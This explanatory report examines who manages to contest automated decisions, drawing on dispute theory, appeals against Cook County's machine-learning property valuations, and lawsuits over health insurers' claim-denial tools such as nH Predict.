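# Who can successfully challenge an automated decision: expertise, time and access in appeals against algorithmic systems

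## What it takes to contest an automated decision

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person or organisation, or that a person makes by largely following a software output. Banks use such decisions to grant or refuse credit, governments to set benefits and tax bills, insurers to approve treatment, and online platforms to remove posts and accounts. Contesting a decision means claiming that it is wrong and asking for a change, by complaint, appeal, resubmission or lawsuit. The procedures for this make up a redress system. Lawmakers increasingly treat them as a basic safeguard. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest certain fully automated decisions, and the Australian government made "contestability" one of the eight principles of its AI Ethics Framework.

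*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) defines contestability as the ability to contest decisions. It analyses 65 submissions that companies, universities, public bodies and individuals sent to the Australian government about its draft AI ethics framework. Some respondents valued contestability in itself, as a democratic right, while others saw it as a means to fairness or accountability. Most imagined the procedures people already use against human decisions, such as internal complaints, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts. Many also asked for human review, meaning reconsideration by a person with the authority and information to change the result. Respondents agreed that the purpose was to protect individuals. In its submission, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, cautioned that a right to contest is only an opportunity, and that people with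 less knowledge, money or time will use it less.

### From a refusal to a remedy

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes a woman whose loan application is rejected by a lender's software. The lender cites an insufficient credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio (the share of her income that goes to debt payments). These reasons satisfy the usual rules on explanation, but they don't let her check the data, test whether a change would alter the result, or compare herself with similar applicants. To reverse the decision, she has to complete eight steps, each of which requires expertise, time or access, meaning access to both the relevant information and someone who can change the outcome.

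She must learn that a decision has been made. Here she gets a letter, but the lender controls whether she is notified, and not every organisation notifies people. Lyons and colleagues cite work by the AI Now Institute, a research group, on US state agencies that used algorithms and failed to notify the people affected or tell them how to appeal.

She must also learn that software made the decision, even if a manager's name is on the letter. This matters because some legal rights cover only automated decisions, and because software repeats its mistakes, so an error in her file may well have affected other applicants. Access to this information can be difficult because organisations sometimes conceal their use of software. The New York police denied any relationship with the facial recognition company Clearview AI until journalists showed otherwise. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi,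 Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines this case among 43 public disputes over AI.

Recognizing that the decision may be wrong takes expertise. People often assume that a computer is more objective than a clerk, and Lyons and colleagues warn that some will therefore never consider that it made a mistake. The applicant has to know roughly how a lender calculates a debt-to-income ratio, and know her own figures well enough to notice a discrepancy.

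Finding the right body to appeal to takes a different kind of expertise. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) proposes Australian administrative law as a model for algorithmic decisions. Under that law, the agency normally reviews its own decision first. A tribunal can then reconsider the facts and make a fresh decision, whereas a court considers only whether the process was lawful and can at most order the agency to decide again. A person with a purely factual complaint therefore gains little by going to court. Private companies may offer only a complaints form, and some people do not use even that. In Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no reply.

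Then she needs evidence, and access matters most at this stage. The party with the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses if nobody does. Houston's school district used a statistical model to rate teachers and dismiss some of them, while the model's maker kept its code and method secret. Twelve teachers and their union sued and won on the ground that they could not meaningfully challenge scores they had no way to check.

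Filing in time is harder than it looks because deadlines usually run from the date of the notice, and the earlier steps use up some of that time. People with two jobs have fewer free evenings to complete those steps before the deadline.

Persisting through refusals takes time and often money. Pi and colleagues catalogued organisations' responses, which included denying responsibility, playing down the harm, claiming trade secrecy, and granting individual exceptions while putting off any wider repair. When Idaho recipients of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, sued over the formula that set their care budgets, the state called the formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to object.

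They won a settlement in 2017, but by 2026 the state had still not fully carried it out. Pi and colleagues therefore treat obtaining the remedy as a separate final stage that needs its own pressure. For the loan applicant, the remedy might be a new decision or a corrected credit file, and either may come after someone else has bought the house.

*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes a shorter sequence, from discovering the harm, through an explanation and an exchange of arguments, to a ruling. Diakopoulos presents it as an idealisation, since it assumes the contester has the power to demand an explanation. It also starts with someone who already knows that an AI system made the decision, so it omits some of the points where people drop out.

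### Contesting, recourse and challenging the system

Computer scientists have written far more about recourse than about contesting decisions. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances so that the model gives a better result. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two by what the person believes. Someone who seeks recourse accepts a loan refusal as correct and, for example, pays off a credit card, while someone who contests it believes the lender misjudged her.

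Freiesleben and colleagues show formally where a misjudgement can arise. Let *y* be 1 if a loan applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The ideal decision equals *y*, but nobody can observe *y* in advance, so the lender looks at features *x*, such as income and debts, and chooses a threshold τ. The best it could do with those features is to approve whenever the true probability of repayment, *p*(*x*), exceeds τ. In practice it approves when an estimated probability exceeds τ, and it computes that estimate from recorded features, which may contain errors. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision epistemically contestable if it departs from the one that *p*(*x*) warrants, and normatively contestable if it departs from *y*. A refused applicant can have only the second kind of complaint if the model is sound and her file is accurate, but she would have repaid.

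Suppose a lender requires a score of 0.80 and an applicant scored 0.73. If her file lists a debt that she cleared years ago, and deleting it would raise her score to 0.84, she should contest the decision. If the file is correct, paying down her debts might raise her score enough. An applicant who follows advice to "reduce your debts" when the file is wrong spends her own money to make up for the lender's error.

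Freiesleben and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the decision maker's own standards, some much easier for an individual to produce than others. A loan applicant can use bank statements to prove that a recorded value is wrong, provided she can see the record. She may already have evidence that the model ignored, such as a signed contract for a better job. The third kind is predictive multiplicity, where other, equally well-supported models make different predictions about her. To show that, she would need the lender's data and the skill to train models on it, so almost no individual could produce this evidence.

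Recourse is also easier for some people than for others. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) gives the example of test scores, which a student who can afford tutoring and repeat attempts can raise far more easily than one who can't.

A person contesting a decision must also choose whether to dispute a fact or a norm. In Diakopoulos's example of a bank loan, the applicant can argue that the bank has her debt-to-income ratio wrong, or that a fair-lending principle should override the bank's cut-off. Correcting the ratio helps only her, while a successful challenge to the cut-off could help everyone the bank refused under it. That challenge requires evidence about many people, though, which one applicant rarely has. Organisations have reason to keep individual remedies separate from challenges to the system, and Pi and colleagues found that they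 often compensated the individual and left the system running.

Whole systems are sometimes abandoned quickly. In 2020, the British government dropped its algorithm for A-level grades, the school-leaving marks that decide university places, in the same year that it drew protests. Pi and colleagues attribute this to a harm that was immediate and easy to trace, and to a cheap alternative. Their cases come from news coverage, incident databases and earlier studies of prominent failures, so failed complaints that drew little attention are largely missing.

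### Naming, blaming, claiming

Four of the applicant's eight steps come before she contacts the lender. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) developed a theory of this early stage in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*. They begin with harm that the injured person has not noticed, as when people downwind of a nuclear test site have cancer and do not know it. Naming happens when a person tells herself that an experience has injured her. Blaming follows when she attributes the injury to another party's fault and believes that something might be done about it. Claiming means taking the grievance to that party and asking for a remedy. A dispute exists only once the other party rejects all or part of the claim, and a delay that she reads as resistance counts as a rejection.

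Their running example is asbestosis. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They could claim compensation only once they came to regard the condition as a disease.

Most injuries never become disputes, and most of those that drop out do so early. This is partly because people who blame themselves for a bad experience are less likely to see it as an injury or to complain. An explanation that lists only the applicant's shortcomings, such as a thin credit history and too much debt, encourages this self-blame.

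Felstiner and colleagues suspected that if social position already shapes who recognizes an injury and who blames someone for it, then small claims courts and free legal services mostly help people who have got that far by themselves, and may widen the gap they were meant to close. They had little data for this, but they did cite a finding that better-off consumers report more dissatisfaction with their purchases, which they attributed to higher expectations rather than worse goods.

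Later scholars treat the sequence as less fixed. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use or cite the theory, identifies many sorting mechanisms that operate before a dispute exists and describes people as moving back and forth along the path. The original essay includes a case in which one person's claim led others to name their own injuries. A woman in Chicago described on television how she had won damages from the police over a strip search after a traffic stop, and hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories.

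### Repeat players and one-shot players

The applicant's opponent is the subject of the other theory. Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), divided the parties to legal disputes into one-shot players, who go to law once or rarely, and repeat players, who face the same kind of dispute many times, have little at stake in any single case and can afford to plan for the long run. An accident victim is a one-shot player and the insurance company a repeat player. Galanter listed nine advantages of the repeat player:

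1. It has been through this before, so it writes the contract and builds the record on which a dispute will turn.
2. It has expertise and specialists at hand, and spreads their cost over many cases.
3. It can develop easy working relations with the officials who run the process.
4. It has a reputation for fighting to keep up, which makes its threats credible.
5. It can play the odds and risk a total loss in some cases for the best result over the whole series, while a one-shot player with a lot at stake has to guard against the worst outcome.
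6. It can lobby over the rules.
7. It can also shape the rules through the cases themselves, by settling those it expects to lose and fighting those likely to set a useful precedent.
8. It can tell which rule changes will have effects on the ground and which will remain symbolic.
9. It can spend what is needed to make favourable rules take hold.

The seventh is the least obvious. Galanter illustrated it with an example from a study of American car dealers who sued manufacturers for cancelling their franchises. A manufacturer could sensibly spend $40,000 on lawyers for a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted guidelines for the future, while the dealer wanted the money.

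Automation plausibly increases several of these advantages. A lender that scores every applicant with one model has all their records and can see which complaints recur, while each applicant sees only their own decision letter.

Galanter's repeat players include poor people, such as those the police arrest again and again for drunkenness, who get none of the benefits of being repeat players. Taxpayers and welfare claimants fall between repeat players and one-shot players, because they receive a new bill each year or a new cheque each month, but most have the resources for one challenge at best. One-shot players sometimes even have an advantage, because they will never meet the opponent again and can fight without fear of reprisal.

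The evidence available to Galanter included a study of 7,900 civil cases in three American cities, in which business and government plaintiffs won more often, and lost less often, than individual plaintiffs. Twenty-five years later, assessments of his theory conflicted. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* (1999) reports that a large body of research supports the relative success of repeat players. Lempert, in *A Classic at 25* (1999), replied that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in litigation, or even that the "haves" come out ahead there. Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Most studies use individuals and organisations as proxies for one-off and repeat players, but organisations also tend to be richer and may bring stronger cases. A finding that hospitals win more often than patients, or companies more often than drivers, fits Galanter's theory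 but does not prove that repeat playing is the cause.

Many one-shot players never contest a decision, which Galanter called "lumping it". He remarked that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents just give up. Advicenow's public summary, *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, describes organising one-shot players into groups as the most promising of the reforms he considered. A union or association that brings a collective complaint on behalf of many affected people becomes a repeat player itself.

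### Three rates and an invented example

Both theories predict who contests and who wins, and testing them takes three measures. The contest rate is the share of adverse decisions that people contest. The win rate is the share of contested decisions that are changed in the contester's favour. The overturn rate is the share of all adverse decisions that are changed in the contester's favour, and it equals the contest rate multiplied by the win rate.

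Imagine two groups, A and B, each of which receives 100 wrong decisions.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 100 |
| Contested | 60 | 20 |
| Won | 48 | 18 |
| Contest rate | 60% | 20% |
| Win rate | 80% | 90% |
| Overturn rate | 48% | 18% |
| Wrong decisions left standing | 52 | 82 |

B's higher win rate does not show that the redress system favours B, because 82 of B's wrong decisions stand, compared with 52 of A's.

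B probably has the higher win rate because of a selection effect, a distortion that arises when people who contest decisions differ from those who don't. Suppose 20 of the errors in each group are glaring, such as a file that belongs to somebody else, and reviewers correct 90% of those. B's members contest only these and win 18. A's members also win 18 of their 20, then contest 40 less obvious errors and win 30, for a total of 48 wins from 60 attempts. Reviewers have treated identical complaints identically, and A's win rate is lower because its members contest harder cases. Reviewers could equally be biased against B. If they would have rejected all of B's less obvious complaints, the table would look the same, because B's members never filed them.

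A low contest rate can also be a sign of strength. Galanter cites figures on the US Solicitor General, who decides when the federal government asks the Supreme Court to hear a case. The office appealed about a tenth of the defeats it could have appealed, and the government won about 70% of those appeals. Its opponents appealed nearly half of their defeats. Group B also files seldom and wins often, but it has missed most of its chances, whereas the Solicitor General chooses cases from a full list with expert advice.

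Selection probably also inflates the most striking figures in Stewart's study of 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained at least partial evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people who obtained none won 1 of 11. The comparison excludes another 17 cases without evidence that were still running. Stewart warns against reading the difference as cause and effect. The classification method may also have widened it. In borderline cases, plaintiffs who could state a specific, testable claim about the system were counted as having partial evidence, so good cases tended to be placed in that group.

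All 200 decisions in the invented example are wrong by stipulation, but many real adverse decisions are correct. If 70 of B's 100 had been correct and all 18 wins had come from the other 30, only 12 errors would remain, and B's low contest rate would be little cause for concern. To tell whether a low contest rate leaves many errors uncorrected, researchers need a measure of error that does not come from the appeals themselves. For property tax, they can compare a computer's valuation of a house with its sale price. In Cook County, Illinois, where owners can appeal such valuations twice, *Fairness Drift* (2026) finds that appeals and what owners gain from them rise steeply with the value of the home.

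## Homeowners appealing computer valuations in Cook County

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago and its nearer suburbs, sends property tax bills to nearly 1.8 million owners. Each bill depends on an official estimate of the property's value. For homes, a machine-learning model makes the first estimate. Staff check its output and people decide every appeal, so the system is only partly automated.

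### From sale prices to a tax bill

According to *model-res-avm*, the Cook County Assessor's Office's public code and documentation for its home valuation model, the model estimates what every home would have sold for in the previous year. It learns from past sales by gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs include floor area, age, location and flood risk. A separate model covers condominiums. According to the office's *How Residential Property Is Valued*, analysts then review the estimates neighbourhood by neighbourhood, correct those for individual homes where necessary, and mail each owner a notice with the value and the home's recorded characteristics.

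Chicago first received values from this county-wide model in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern and western suburbs in 2023. Until 2018 the county used a separate linear regression for each township, and staff then made manual adjustments that they did not document. *Fairness Drift* reports that the average gap between a home's value and its sale price in Chicago fell from 40% in 2018 to 28% in 2021. Homeowners still have plenty of reason to appeal. The county often has no record of a home's condition or interior, according to *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (2025) by Maria Pappas, the county's Treasurer, whose office analysed more than two million appeals.

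Owners could always download the model's code, but the Cook County Assessor's Office's *Does Location Really Matter* (2025) concedes that reading it takes a sophisticated understanding of data science. In September 2025 the office launched an online report that shows owners the five sales that most influenced their home's estimated value, along with the home's recorded details. Houston's teachers had nothing comparable and had to sue. The Cook County report came too late to affect the appeals described below.

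A home's assessed value is 10% of its estimated market value. The state multiplies this by a factor that evens out assessments between counties, and the county subtracts any exemptions. Each school district, city or park district then sets a tax rate by dividing the sum it wants to raise by the total taxable value in its area:

- taxable value = 0.10 × market value × state factor − exemptions
- a district's rate = sum to be raised ÷ total taxable value in the district
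- bill = taxable value × the combined rates of all the districts

Suppose a home has a market value of $400,000, the state factor is 3, exemptions total $10,000 and the combined rate is 7%. The taxable value is $110,000 and the bill is $7,700.

The second formula makes the tax close to zero-sum. For example, a town might need to raise $40,000 from two houses with taxable values of $100,000 each and a shop with a taxable value of $200,000. The rate is 10%, and each house owes $10,000. If the shop's owner wins a cut to $100,000, the total taxable value falls to $300,000, the rate rises to 13.3%, and each house owes $13,333. The homeowners' bills have risen, but they have no decision of their own to contest because the valuations of their houses have not changed.

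### Two chances to appeal

The county revalues a third of its territory each year. A value normally stands until the next revaluation, so a successful appeal can save money for three years.

Homeowners have one month after the new values are released to appeal to the Assessor's Office, for instance because the recorded floor area is wrong or similar homes have lower values. Analysts in the same office decide these appeals. Once the office publishes its revised, or certified, values, owners have another month to appeal to the Board of Review, an independent county agency, even if they skipped the first stage. There the owner or a lawyer meets an analyst to argue the case. The Board's value determines the tax bill. Filing with the Board is free, and homeowners don't need a lawyer at either stage. Owners who are still dissatisfied can appeal to a state board, which had more than 80,000 cases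 waiting in June 2022, or go to court. Both can take years.

### Who files and who wins

In an appendix to *Fairness Drift*, Meng Liu of Washington University in St. Louis analysed 3.7 million annual valuations of residential properties for tax years 2021 to 2024. Owners appealed 13.4% of them to the Assessor's Office. Of these appellants, 50.4% ended up with a lower value after both stages of appeal, and 62% used a professional agent.

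Liu compared homes of the same property class in the same township and year. When one home was worth twice as much as another, its owner was about 4.5 percentage points more likely to file an appeal, a difference equal to a third of the average filing rate. Among owners who filed, the owner of the more valuable home was about 16 points more likely to win and received a reduction about 2 points larger. These figures are converted from Liu's estimates of 6.5, 23 and 3 points for a one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of value, which means a home worth about 2.7 times as much.

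The pattern for race is different. In a neighbourhood where all residents are Black or Hispanic, the filing rate is 5.4 points lower than in one with homes of equal value and no Black or Hispanic residents. Appellants there are also 12.4 points less likely to have an agent, but they are 7.7 points more likely to win, and their reductions are about 2 points larger. When Liu averaged the reductions over all homes, including those whose owners never filed, the difference between the two neighbourhoods was too small to distinguish from zero. The same averaging did not close the gap by home value.

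These filing rates leave out owners who went straight to the Board. Pappas counted appeals at both stages and found that homeowners contested 27% of valuations between 2021 and 2023. The table groups her figures by the median household income of the neighbourhood. The overturn rates calculated from her figures are shares of all valuations, because nobody knows which valuations were wrong.

| Median household income | Contest rate | Win rate | Overturn rate |
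|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 11.0% | 38.2% | 4.2% |
| $50,000–74,999 | 19.4% | 35.7% | 6.9% |
| $75,000–99,999 | 25.5% | 37.8% | 9.6% |
| $100,000–149,999 | 35.3% | 40.1% | 14.2% |
| $150,000 or more | 45.7% | 43.6% | 19.9% |

Most of the gap comes from how often owners file appeals. If owners in the poorest neighbourhoods had won as often as those in the richest but filed at their actual rate, their overturn rate would have risen only from 4.2% to 4.8%. If they had filed as often as those in the richest but won at their actual rate, it would have reached 17%, assuming the extra cases were as strong as the ones they brought.

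Money explains some of this, because lawyers usually take a percentage of the tax saved and so look for clients in expensive areas. Pappas also cites two Chicago professors, Rachel Weber and Daniel McMillen, who suggested in 2010 that poorer and minority owners may have less time to appeal and be less confident that they can influence officials. But income is only part of the explanation. In the few low-income neighbourhoods of the northern suburbs, owners appealed 64% of valuations in the 2022 revaluation, compared with about 16% in Chicago neighbourhoods of similar income the year before.

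Whether owners benefit from appeals depends heavily on who has to do the work. Condominium associations often file a single appeal on behalf of every owner in the building, so even those who never looked at the notice benefit. Oakland, a majority-Black area of Chicago with a median household income below $28,000, had a residential appeal rate of 46% in 2021 and a high success rate for condominium appeals. In one neighbourhood of Gage Park, a Latino area with a higher income, 5% of owners appealed.

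### Whether non-appellants had less to complain about

Liu suggests that owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents may appeal mainly when the overvaluation is obvious. Such a selection effect would fit the pattern in these neighbourhoods, where few owners file, they have less professional help, and they win more often. Denied health insurance claims are also rarely appealed, and those appeals often succeed.

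Owners of expensive homes file more appeals and also win more often. This is hard to explain by a greater willingness to file weak cases, which should lower their success rate. They may have better evidence or larger errors in their valuations, or reviewers may be more receptive to them. Part of the relationship may also be an artefact, because Liu measures a home's worth by the value on the notice. A home that the model has overvalued therefore counts as more expensive and also has a stronger case.

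Liu could not observe overvaluation among people who did not appeal, and so treats these patterns as descriptive. Sale prices allow a rough check. The table shows Liu's average error for houses that sold and Pappas's appeal rates for all residential property.

| Area and year of revaluation | Average error | Contest rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern suburbs, 2022 | 16% | 53% | 46% |
| Chicago, 2021 | 28% | 43% | 47% |
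| Southern and western suburbs, 2023 | 27% | 32% | 51% |

Owners appealed most where the valuations were most accurate. In the south, owners appealed least and won most often, and price changes give another reason to suspect that many who did not appeal had a good case. Prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, and then the boom stalled. The model, trained on sales from the boom, set values too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest. In the poorest southern neighbourhoods, owners appealed 16% of valuations that year. The comparison between accuracy and appeal rates is limited because the average error includes homes that the model undervalued, whose owners had nothing to gain from an appeal.

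Low appeal rates can also have a benign cause. Between 2018 and 2021, the appeal rate fell by half or more in at least ten predominantly Black areas of Chicago. Pappas attributes this to the Assessor's new valuations, which were lower in several of those areas and gave owners less reason to appeal.

Selection also makes it hard to judge how much lawyers help. Homeowners who represented themselves won 45% of the time, while those with a lawyer or tax representative won 38%. Weber and McMillen thought that lawyers might "go fishing" for clients and bring many weak cases, which would lower their success rate even if their help was good.

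Some evidence contradicts the finding that appellants in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods do better. Pappas found that 44% of appeals succeeded in majority-Black neighbourhoods and 48% in majority-white ones in revaluation years, without adjusting for home values. She also cites a 2022 study by Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard, who compared homeowners within the same Cook County neighbourhoods. They found that Black and Hispanic owners were less likely to appeal, less likely to succeed if they did, and received smaller reductions when they succeeded. This can be true even if appellants in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods do better, because an owner's race can differ from the neighbourhood's majority, but the evidence doesn't establish that minority owners who appeal are more likely to succeed.

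### Why unequal appeals did not undo the reform

There was good reason to expect appeals to cancel any improvement from the new model. In 2017 the *Chicago Tribune*, working with University of Chicago researchers, found that wealthier homeowners appealed more and won larger reductions, even though their homes were more likely to be undervalued already.

In a fair property tax, the ratio of assessed value to sale price would be the same for cheap and expensive homes. In Chicago in 2020, the ratio fell as the price rose, with a slope of −0.43 when both are in logarithms, so a home that sold for $543,000 had a ratio about 35% lower than one that sold for $200,000. Liu used 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022 to compare the change in Chicago's slope in 2021 with the change in suburbs where the new model was not yet in use. The slope rose by 0.216, which narrows the 35% gap to about 19%. Liu estimates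 that this saves the owner of the cheaper home about $660 a year, if the whole change came from lowering that home's assessed value.

Liu then repeated the estimate with the values that stood after each stage of appeal.

| Value used | Slope in 2020 | Change due to reform | Homes with a changed value | Average reduction, all homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the notice | −0.430 | +0.216 | – | – |
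| After Assessor appeals | −0.432 | +0.219 | 9.8% | 0.5% |
| After Board appeals | −0.433 | +0.216 | 15.1% | 1.2% |

The gain survived because appeals, though unequal, changed values very little. Across all homes, a home worth 2.7 times as much as another gets a reduction only 0.86 percentage points larger from a year's appeals. That difference would change the slope by about 0.01, while the reform changed it by more than twenty times as much. The cleanest comparison is 2021, when all of Chicago's values were new, because in other years the value on the notice already includes reductions from earlier appeals. In 2021, too, the three estimates for each quarter differ by less than 0.01.

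Liu's method subtracts any inequality in appeals that existed before the reform, so it shows that appeals did not cancel the improvement, but not whether they treat owners fairly. It covers only houses that sold, and compares them only within townships. About half of the original slope remained. Because the reform reached the county in three large regions, the statistical evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of sales. In the suburbs, the new model brought no detectable improvement in the slope, so there was no gain for appeals to reduce. The old values in the north had already been fairly accurate, and rising prices in the south had corrected part of the problem before the model arrived.

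Besides a new algorithm, the reform brought better data and, in 2021 only, an extra step that shifted whole price bands towards actual sale prices. Chicago's 2024 revaluation, which omitted that step, kept about 70% of the flattening.

Finally, the slope measures assessed values, not tax rates. When a business owner wins an appeal and the tax rate goes up for everyone else, the ratio of a home's assessed value to its sale price stays the same.

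### Appeals by business owners

To measure that effect, Pappas simulated the 2021 to 2023 bills without appeals, by adding back every reduction and recalculating the tax rates. Business owners contested 64% of their valuations. They appealed in all three years on 47% of business properties, while homeowners did so on 11% of homes. In Galanter's terms, many of the business owners were repeat players. Businesses won about 90% of all the value removed on appeal and saved $3.3 billion in tax, or 12.5%. Homeowners paid $1.9 billion more, or 6.9%. The other $1.4 billion would have gone to special districts that collect tax on the growth in local property values, and nobody was billed for it. Pappas counts apartment buildings with seven or more units as businesses, so some of the savings went to landlords.

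Bills rose by 9.8% in neighbourhoods where the median income was below $50,000 and by 5.2% in those where it was $150,000 or more. Owners in the poorer neighbourhoods had appealed less, and their local tax base usually contained more business property.

The Cook County Assessor's Office valued business property mainly by income capitalisation, not with its machine-learning model. Its data team describes the office's predictive models as covering residential and condominium property. *Analysis of Commercial Valuation Practice in the Cook County Property Tax System* (Myers, Cornell and Rape, 2024), a study commissioned by the county, explains the income method, which divides the net income a building is expected to earn in a year by a rate of return. A building that earns $1 million is worth $12.5 million at a rate of 8% and $10 million at 10%, so a modest disagreement over the rate can change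 the valuation by millions of dollars. The office takes rents and rates from commercial databases, industry surveys and past appeals.

The owner of an office block knows its rents and costs and is not legally required to disclose them to the Assessor, which reverses the usual imbalance of information. Owners supply these figures when they appeal to the Board, so the Board had far more of them than the Assessor's Office, which made the first valuation. Pappas notes that the Assessor's Office had never formally asked for the Board's records.

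None of this shows that the reductions were wrong, and Pappas did not examine their accuracy. Myers and colleagues did, by comparing values with sale prices. The industry standard is a median ratio of value to price between 90% and 110%. After Board appeals, the median for business property was 99% in Chicago in 2021, 81% in the southern suburbs in 2020 and 72% in the northern suburbs in 2022. In Chicago, the Assessor had set business values too high overall, and the Board brought them to about the right level. Appeals also raised homeowners' bills most there, by 16% in 2021, so part of the $1.9 billion corrected an overcharge to businesses. In the suburbs, the Board either cut values that were already too low or lowered values to below the standard. The sales date from the pandemic, which may have distorted all three figures.

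Some of the evidence that business owners filed was poor. *New Analysis Finds Commercial Appeals Often Underestimate Market Value*, from the Cook County Assessor's Office, compared appraisals from commercial appeals with sale prices. For each of the three firms that wrote the most appraisals, at least half were below 60% of the sale price. The office is in the dispute with the Board, and its sample contained only 60 appraisals.

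After Chicago's 2024 revaluation, the Board cut commercial values by 17% and residential values by 1%, and homeowners' share of the total tax bill rose from about 51% to 54%, according to The Real Deal's *Chicago homeowners to pay majority of property taxes* (2025). A University of Chicago report, as summarised in the Cook County Assessor's Office's *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms*, estimates that commercial appeals move 3% to 4% of the tax base onto homes every year, and concludes that they have effectively undone the Assessor's attempt to shift the burden towards business. The improvement in the first valuations of homes survived, even though homeowners appealed unequally.

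Myers and colleagues recommended that the Assessor and the Board share their data and agree on a method. After the two offices adopted many of the proposals, the Board cut commercial values in the northern suburbs by 14% in 2025, compared with 20% in 2022, according to the Cook County Assessor's Office's *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment*. Homes still made up their largest share of the tax base there since the office began tracking it in 2019.

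## Patients and hospitals contesting denied health insurance claims

In American health insurance, a patient and a hospital can both contest the same denial, whereas business owners and homeowners in Cook County contest separate property valuations, which the Assessor reaches by different methods. If an insurer refuses to pay for a scan, either the patient has to pay or the hospital goes without the money. The patient is usually a one-shot player, while the hospital sends claims to the same insurers every day and employs staff to pursue them.

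### How an insurer handles a claim

For some treatments, the doctor must ask the insurer for approval in advance, known as prior authorisation. For the rest, the insurer decides whether to pay after the patient has had the treatment. Billing staff at the clinic or hospital enter codes for the procedure and diagnosis and send them to the insurer as a claim. The insurer's software checks the claim, and the insurer then pays it, denies it or passes it to an employee.

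Outsiders know little about how insurers divide this work between software and staff, but the reasons insurers give for denials offer some idea of the checks involved. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans that individuals buy on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. For in-network claims, which come from providers contracted with the insurer, administrative problems such as duplicate claims or missing information made up 25% of the reasons. Services that the plan excludes made up 13%, and missing prior authorisations or referrals 9%. Only 5% concerned medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needed the treatment. Insurers labelled 36% "other". A computer could make most of these checks without medical judgement.

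After a denial, the clinic or hospital can correct the claim and resubmit it, appeal, absorb the loss or bill the patient. The patient can ask the insurer to reconsider through an internal appeal. If the insurer still refuses, an independent reviewer may be able to overrule it. But federal rules allow this external review only for denials based on medical necessity, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* (2026), so most denials do not qualify.

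Horný and Hoagland (2026) argue in *Health Insurance Claim Denials* that automation has made it much cheaper for insurers to deny claims they will eventually have to pay, which may lead them to deny more of the doubtful ones. They add that providers' automated billing may also introduce errors. They do not estimate the size of either effect.

### The lawsuits over nH Predict and PxDx

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the public Medicare insurance for older people. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and that Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued in November 2023.

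The suit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with a database of about six million earlier patients. Internal documents obtained by the news site STAT set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and Potter writes that those who missed it risked discipline.

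nH Predict predicts a patient's length of stay, and the parties dispute how closely staff had to follow that prediction when deciding coverage. If staff had little choice, the tool effectively made the decision, even if a person signed the denial letter. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that UnitedHealth has described the tool as merely a guide. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies almost all the allegations but admits that an affiliate insured Lokken, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that his plan did not cover the services he received after the denial. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool, and its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) states that physicians made every such denial individually and that the company did not use nH Predict to make them.

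The most widely repeated figure from the Lokken suit is a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. If these figures are right, then for every 10,000 denials, patients appealed 20 and won 18. Nobody reviewed the other 9,980, so the true error rate could be 90%, or it could be far lower if patients appealed only the most obvious mistakes. Appeals would also have given patients little protection, because 9,982 of the 10,000 denials would have stood, whether or not they were right.

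In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed those for breach of contract. These rest on plan documents promising that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth tried and failed to limit the evidence it initially had to hand over. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. A September 2026 order gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. By then no court had certified the case as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs sue for everyone affected. For six of the eight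 patients, the plaintiff is now an estate, a trust or an executor.

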